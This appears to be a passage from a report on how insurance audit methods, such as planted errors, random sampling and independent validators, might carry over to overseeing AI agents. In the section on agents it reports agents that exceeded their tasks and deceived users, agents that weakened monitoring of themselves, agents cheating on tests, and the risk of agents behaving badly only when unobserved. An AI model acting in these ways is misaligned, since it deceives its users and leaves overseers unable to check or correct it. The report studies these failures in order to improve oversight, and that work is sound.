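This limits how much planted cases can help an insurer. If the insurer plants only files with a misapplied rule, its reviewers may get better at finding those without getting better at noticing an undisclosed illness. The insurer also cannot plant an error that nobody has thought of, such as a mistaken assumption that the whole industry shares.

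Planted cases take up reviewers' time as well. If 1% of 1,000 decisions are wrong, raising the error rate to 10% would require 100 planted errors, because

(10 + 100) / (1,000 + 100) = 10%

Reviewers would then spend about 9% of their time on cases that don't affect a customer.

Airport screening software already inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags and alerts screeners immediately when they have found a planted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that did not, though detailed performance data are secret. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues did not report recognising any planted mammogram, so a similar audit is possible in medicine.

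Employers should be careful about which cases they give feedback on. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every search increased the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear, probably because nearly every answer confirmed that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues found that giving feedback only on planted cases improved accuracy.

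Planted errors could also make it cheaper to motivate reviewers. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Bastani and Cachon showing that keeping people attentive costs more as AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this holds for any scheme that pays only for accuracy.

Suppose a careful check always finds an error and costs the reviewer $1 of effort. If the employer pays a bonus *R* for each correct decision, checking is worthwhile only if

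*R* × *p* > $1

The bonus must exceed $20 if the model is wrong 5% of the time and $1,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time, and the employer pays it on almost every decision. If the employer instead plants errors in 2% of cases and pays reviewers a little over $50 for each one they catch, checking is worthwhile for them however accurate the model is, and the average cost is only slightly more than $1 per decision. The calculation assumes that reviewers weigh costs and rewards rationally and cannot recognise the planted cases. Yin and colleagues did not test the scheme on people.

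### Other remedies

**Second reviewers.** Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect (people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare) and another in which it did not. As with long-term care prices, an extra reviewer adds little if everyone misses the same errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combining people with AI worked best because people and AI made different mistakes.

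**Workload limits.** More time alone may not solve the problem of rare errors. In the experiments that Becker and colleagues reviewed, the effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which parts of an image they had not examined. Time still matters for another reason, because De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people rely more on automated advice. *Flow-by-Flow* argues for limiting the number of AI outputs that reach people, but it does not test a daily limit.

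**Deciding before seeing the model's answer.** *EduPanel* offers only indirect support for deciding first. Experts rated first and could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's. When the AI was wrong, they revised 21% of 312 ratings, and the AI misled them in only 17% of those revisions. But they also adopted the AI's rating in only 16% of cases where it was right. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's rating first, so it does not show how much deciding first helped.

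The link between missed targets and wandering thoughts suggests that taking breaks or rotating between tasks might help. Dewis and colleagues did not test either, so for now both are only plausible recommendations.

**Rewards and explanations.** *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, though how often a target appeared mattered more than the reward. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's reasons, or its confidence in its answer, made no significant difference to overall performance.

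When software selects suspicious decisions for review, errors are common among the cases reviewers see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for US food benefits, assuming that 80% of flagged cases contained real errors. When the AI flagged 80% of the errors it could detect and reviewers corrected 60% of those, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors. The number was the same when the AI flagged 60% and reviewers corrected 80%, because either combination fixes 48% of detectable errors. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 24 or 25. The correction rates are assumed, so an agency would have to measure its own reviewers' rate, for example with planted errors, before relying on such a forecast.

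## What carries over to overseeing AI agents

A pricing model only produces a number, while an AI agent takes actions. It might read a claim, look up the policy, write to the customer and order a payment. Insurers have begun to use agents for small claims and for preparing files. They oversee these agents much as they oversee models, usually with a person checking at the end of the process.

### Agents already at work in insurance

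In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo, a system of seven agents, in Australia. It handles claims under A$500 for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. These claims could take four days or more because staff were busy with more complex claims. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* explains the steps with an imaginary customer who claims A$250 after a 20-hour power cut.

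1. A planner agent starts the work, while a cyber agent watches over data security.
2. A coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food.
3. A weather agent checks that there was a storm that fits the claim.
4. A fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
5. A payout agent works out the amount.
6. An audit agent reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay.

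The agents finish within five minutes of the customer filing the claim. Total processing time fell from about seven days to less than one. Allianz says it never automates the decision to pay. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that possible rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and that managers use dashboards to compare the AI's outputs with the actual outcomes of claims.

In 2025, Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims with no human involvement, and its software sent uncertain cases to staff. Other insurers are testing agents on paperwork. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* describes agents that read brokers' submissions and flag missing information before an underwriter decides.

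Allianz's published results are about speed. Neither article gives an error rate, the number of claims each employee handles or the share of recommendations that employees change. The dashboards may miss errors, because if an employee accepts a wrong recommendation, the outcome will match the AI's output.

The employee's main evidence is a summary written by one of the agents. To check the weather agent's finding, someone would have to look up the power cut separately, much as life insurers order a urine test instead of rereading the application. Allianz could do this for a few hundred randomly chosen claims a year at little cost. Nemo is easy to audit because its claims are small and similar, but many other agents do larger and more varied work.

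### Five assumptions behind the insurance methods

Insurers' methods of checking decisions work best when the decisions are alike enough for a sample to be informative, a reviewer can recognise an error afterwards, and the firm can undo the harm. They also work best when the system stays the same between audits and does not act on the people who oversee it.

Staff can correct errors more easily when a system's decisions are similar. When a claims model makes a mistake, the cause is often a rule or data source that affects thousands of other claims, so staff who find a few errors can correct the rest. An AI agent may settle a claim in the morning and reorganise a database in the afternoon, and staff may learn nothing about one task from a mistake in the other. They can still estimate the agent's error rate from a random sample of its work.

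**Recognisable errors.** A reviewer with the policy and the weather records can tell within minutes whether Allianz should have paid for spoiled food. Other insurance errors take decades to appear, so a model's errors are not always easy to recognise. An agent's errors can also be hard to recognise because the record of what happened may be the agent's own account. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to deceive. The list covers only cases that came to light, so it does not show how common such cases are, but it suggests that reviewers need records the agent cannot edit, such as the bank's own log of payments.

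**Reversible harm.** Australian insurers could refund missing discounts years later, but a health insurer cannot give back weeks of care lost to a wrong denial, so this condition also fails in parts of insurance. Whether an agent's mistakes can be reversed depends on what it has access to. Allianz can absorb a wrong payment of A$250, but if an agent emails medical records to a stranger or deletes the only copy of a file, an audit the next day cannot undo the harm.

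**A stable system.** A claims model usually stays the same until the insurer changes it, although the insurer's customers and their claims may change. An agent often runs on a model from an outside supplier, who may replace it every few months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company while three new models came out for its main AI coding tool, between September 2025 and February 2026. A new model can behave very differently from the one it replaces. Suppose an insurer's audits find that its agent skips a required check in 1% of claims. If the supplier's next model skips it in 10%, the insurer won't be able to tell from the old audits.

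**Agents may react to oversight, as some people do.** A pricing model cannot detect an audit, but some life insurance applicants answer more honestly when they might have to take a test. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. Sampling assumes that the chance of checking a case is unrelated to whether the case is wrong. If an agent misbehaves only when it expects no check, even a very large sample will show no misbehavior.

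A system like Nemo meets the first three conditions fairly well, and Allianz can partly ensure the other two by retesting the system after every update and keeping the logs where the agents can't access them. An agent that can use a company's email, files and bank account may meet none of the five.

### What five reviewers can see

In this invented example, a firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day and five people review them. Each reviewer examines 120 actions a day, at four minutes each, so together they see 600, or 0.6%. If ten actions a day are seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is

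1 − 0.994¹⁰ ≈ 6%

Over 20 working days there are 200 such actions, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.994²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

The team therefore has a 30% chance of going a month without seeing a serious error. On average it will see 1.2 of the 200.

Reviewers can also miss errors in the actions they check. Only one action in 10,000 is seriously wrong, so each reviewer would come across one about every 83 working days. In the search game described earlier, players found 27% of the rarest targets. The table shows what happens if these reviewers do no better, and if software chooses the 600 riskiest actions for them to review, assuming that 30% of the serious errors are among those 600.

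| How the firm picks the 600 actions | Chance that reviewers see an error in a day | In 20 days | Chance that they notice one in a day, if they notice 27% | In 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6% | 70% | 1.6% | 28% |
| By risk | 97% | nearly 100% | 57% | nearly 100% |

Selecting by risk is much better when someone knows what a risky action looks like, such as a large payment to a new account. However, the reviewers would never see a kind of error that the software ignores. The firm could keep 100 of the 600 reviews for a random sample, but if three of the ten daily errors are of that kind, it would need about 230 working days to have an even chance of sampling one.

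Single actions can also be the wrong thing to sample. An agent might open a customer's file, copy it to a shared folder and then send someone a link to that folder. Each step may be allowed, but together they leak the file. If reviewers sample single actions at random, the chance that they see all three is about 2 in 10 million:

0.006³ ≈ 0.0000002

The team would do better to read tasks from beginning to end. But if the 100,000 actions make up 2,000 tasks of 50 actions each, it has time for only 12 a day.

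Limits on permissions reduce harm even when nobody notices the error. If no agent can pay out more than A$500 without approval, ten wrong payments cost at most A$5,000. The firm can also list the actions it could not undo and have reviewers examine each one before it happens. If there are 500 of these a day, the five reviewers could examine them all and still have time for 100 other actions. This review only works if the list is complete and the agents can't get the same result another way.

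Automatic checks can cover all 100,000 actions if someone can write down the rule. For example, software could stop any payment that exceeds the policy's limit or goes to an account that doesn't belong to the customer. Suppose such checks stop eight of the ten daily errors. The other two are probably of kinds that nobody thought of, and a random sample of 600 actions a day has only a 21% chance of including at least one such error in 20 days. The firm still needs the sample because it is the only item on this list that looks for unexpected errors.

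### When reviewers cannot keep up

Approving actions in advance works only if people look at what they approve. A study by He and colleagues provides some of the best evidence on what happens to review when AI greatly increases the amount of work to review. It covers 196,212 changes that 802 developers proposed to a company's software from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company told its engineers to double their output with AI. Ten months later they had roughly done so, and the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

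| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

For every 100 changes before the target, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, but the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

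When approvals double and the number of comments stays the same, reviewers are probably spending less time on each change, although a reviewer may read good code carefully and approve it without comment. People who approve an agent's requests to run a command or send a payment could easily fall into the habit of rushing too, since each request interrupts other work and most are harmless.

The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, including code that is hard to maintain. A reversal also requires someone to notice the problem, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. Still, this is some evidence that a firm can leave many changes to automated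 review without immediate trouble, at least when it can reverse a bad change. The company was also unusually well placed to use AI, because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

### When an AI does the checking

An AI reviewer can read every action, which no team of five could do. If it catches 90% of serious errors, one of the ten in the example gets through each day. A second AI reviewer that makes unrelated mistakes would reduce this to one every ten days. But if four of the ten come from a blind spot that the agent and both reviewers share, at least four get through every day, however many similar reviewers the firm adds. Long-term care insurers had the same problem with human reviewers, who all relied on the same evidence.

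AI reviewers tend to make the same criticisms more often than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. The study measured what reviewers noticed, not what they all missed, so it is only indirect evidence of shared blind spots. But a second AI that repeats the first one's criticisms adds less to a review than a person would.

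The AI reviewers were still useful. When they made a criticism that no human reviewer had made, it was correct 81.8% of the time. Three of them together criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. The study recommends adding AI reviewers to a human panel rather than replacing the panel with them.

Agents that check each other can also fail because none of them takes responsibility for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. Each had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than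 $1,000 per patient.

The agents could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The researchers measured how many cases the software caught when the agents had to choose. They typically ran each combination of model and team about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tested, the team's software caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

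More capable models did not always have larger gaps. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a task that required agents to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. A firm that tested its team only on the news task would have had no warning about the sepsis task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then required a separate agent, a fellow programmer or the project manager, depending on the version, to approve each piece of work. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable solution was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole team.

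The gap in the sepsis task may have arisen because agents in teams tested the finished software less often than a single agent did and were less likely to fix the problems they found. They also tended to stay within their own part of the job. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the explanation fitted the news task less well. Another Anthropic model classified the agents' behaviour from the task records, so the analysis depends partly on that model's judgement. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, but they had no obvious commercial reason to find that its models behave worse in teams.

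The results come from one family of models in tasks designed to force a choice between safety and cost. They still matter for a system like Nemo, in which each agent checks one part of a claim. The coverage, weather and payout agents could each pass separate tests, and the system could still pay the wrong claims. An insurer should therefore test the system on complete claims, as Australian insurers should have tested final prices, and make somebody responsible for the result.

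A firm also needs to measure what its AI reviewer misses. NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search records of past tests for agents that had cheated, for example by finding information the test was not supposed to give them. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but NIST warned that the tool could still have missed some. Confirming flagged cases removes false alarms, but to estimate how many cases the tool misses, people have to read a random sample of the records it did not flag.

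### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal systems and compared the staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users, so outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

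The six have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment team. They have far more access than many insurers get when they validate a vendor's model without its code. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require METR to remove some information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

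Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. According to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, which is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies and refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to the company. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of those employees. It also accepts free use of AI companies' models. SE Gyges adds that METR received $10 million through a programme funded by a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, but under Solvency II, insurers have to consider similar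 ties when they judge whether an outside validator is independent.

SE Gyges's other objections concern numbers and power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so six people cannot follow everything Anthropic does. They don't need to follow everything if they act as validators, who examine systems and procedures instead of individual decisions. In that role their expertise matters more than their number. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

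The criticism that METR lacks power is harder to answer. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank cannot dismiss them. When the European Central Bank investigated banks' models, it could restrict their use and require changes. METR can publish its findings, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and SE Gyges points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic announced the terms a month after SE Gyges wrote, and its promise not to veto publication answers part of the criticism, but not the part about METR's lack of power.

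METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report under this arrangement, examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, not just the categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers.

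METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential too, but the public relies on them to make the bank fix a problem, while an evaluator that can only publish depends much more on what it is allowed to print.

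### Whether model risk management extends to agents

The case for extending model risk management to AI agents is that most of its procedures do not require the model to be a formula. A firm that uses agents still needs to know which ones it has, what they are for and who is responsible for each. It also needs someone who didn't build the agents to test them, and that person needs enough standing to get changes made. Canada's insurance regulator includes AI in its definition of a model. Allianz already registers every use of AI and assesses its risks from the first idea until it retires the system.

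The case against applying model risk management to AI agents is that an agent is more like an employee than a formula. A validator can test a pricing model on the kinds of customers it will be used for, but nobody can list everything that an agent with access to email and a bank account might do. US banking agencies left agents out of their 2026 guidance on model risk. On this view, firms should borrow from the controls they use on staff by giving each agent only the access it needs, preventing any agent from both requesting and approving a payment, and keeping records that the agent cannot change.

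Which view fits better depends largely on what the agent can do. Nemo performs one task within a low spending limit, so an insurer could validate it much like a claims model. For an agent with wider access, the model inventory should list its purpose along with the systems it can change, the largest payment it can make and the actions that nobody could undo. The firm could then decide how closely to check each agent based on the harm it could do as well as the importance of its intended task.

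Timing is a problem on either view. If an insurer had started a typical six-month validation when the first of the three new coding models came out in September 2025, the other two would have come out before the validation finished.

Repeated testing can partly solve this, because a computer can run an agent on the same tasks after every update. Srinivasan and colleagues' 30 or so runs would usually reveal a common failure. If an agent fails in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 30 runs is about 4%. If it fails in 1% of runs, that chance is 74%, and the insurer would need about 300 runs to reduce the chance to 5%.
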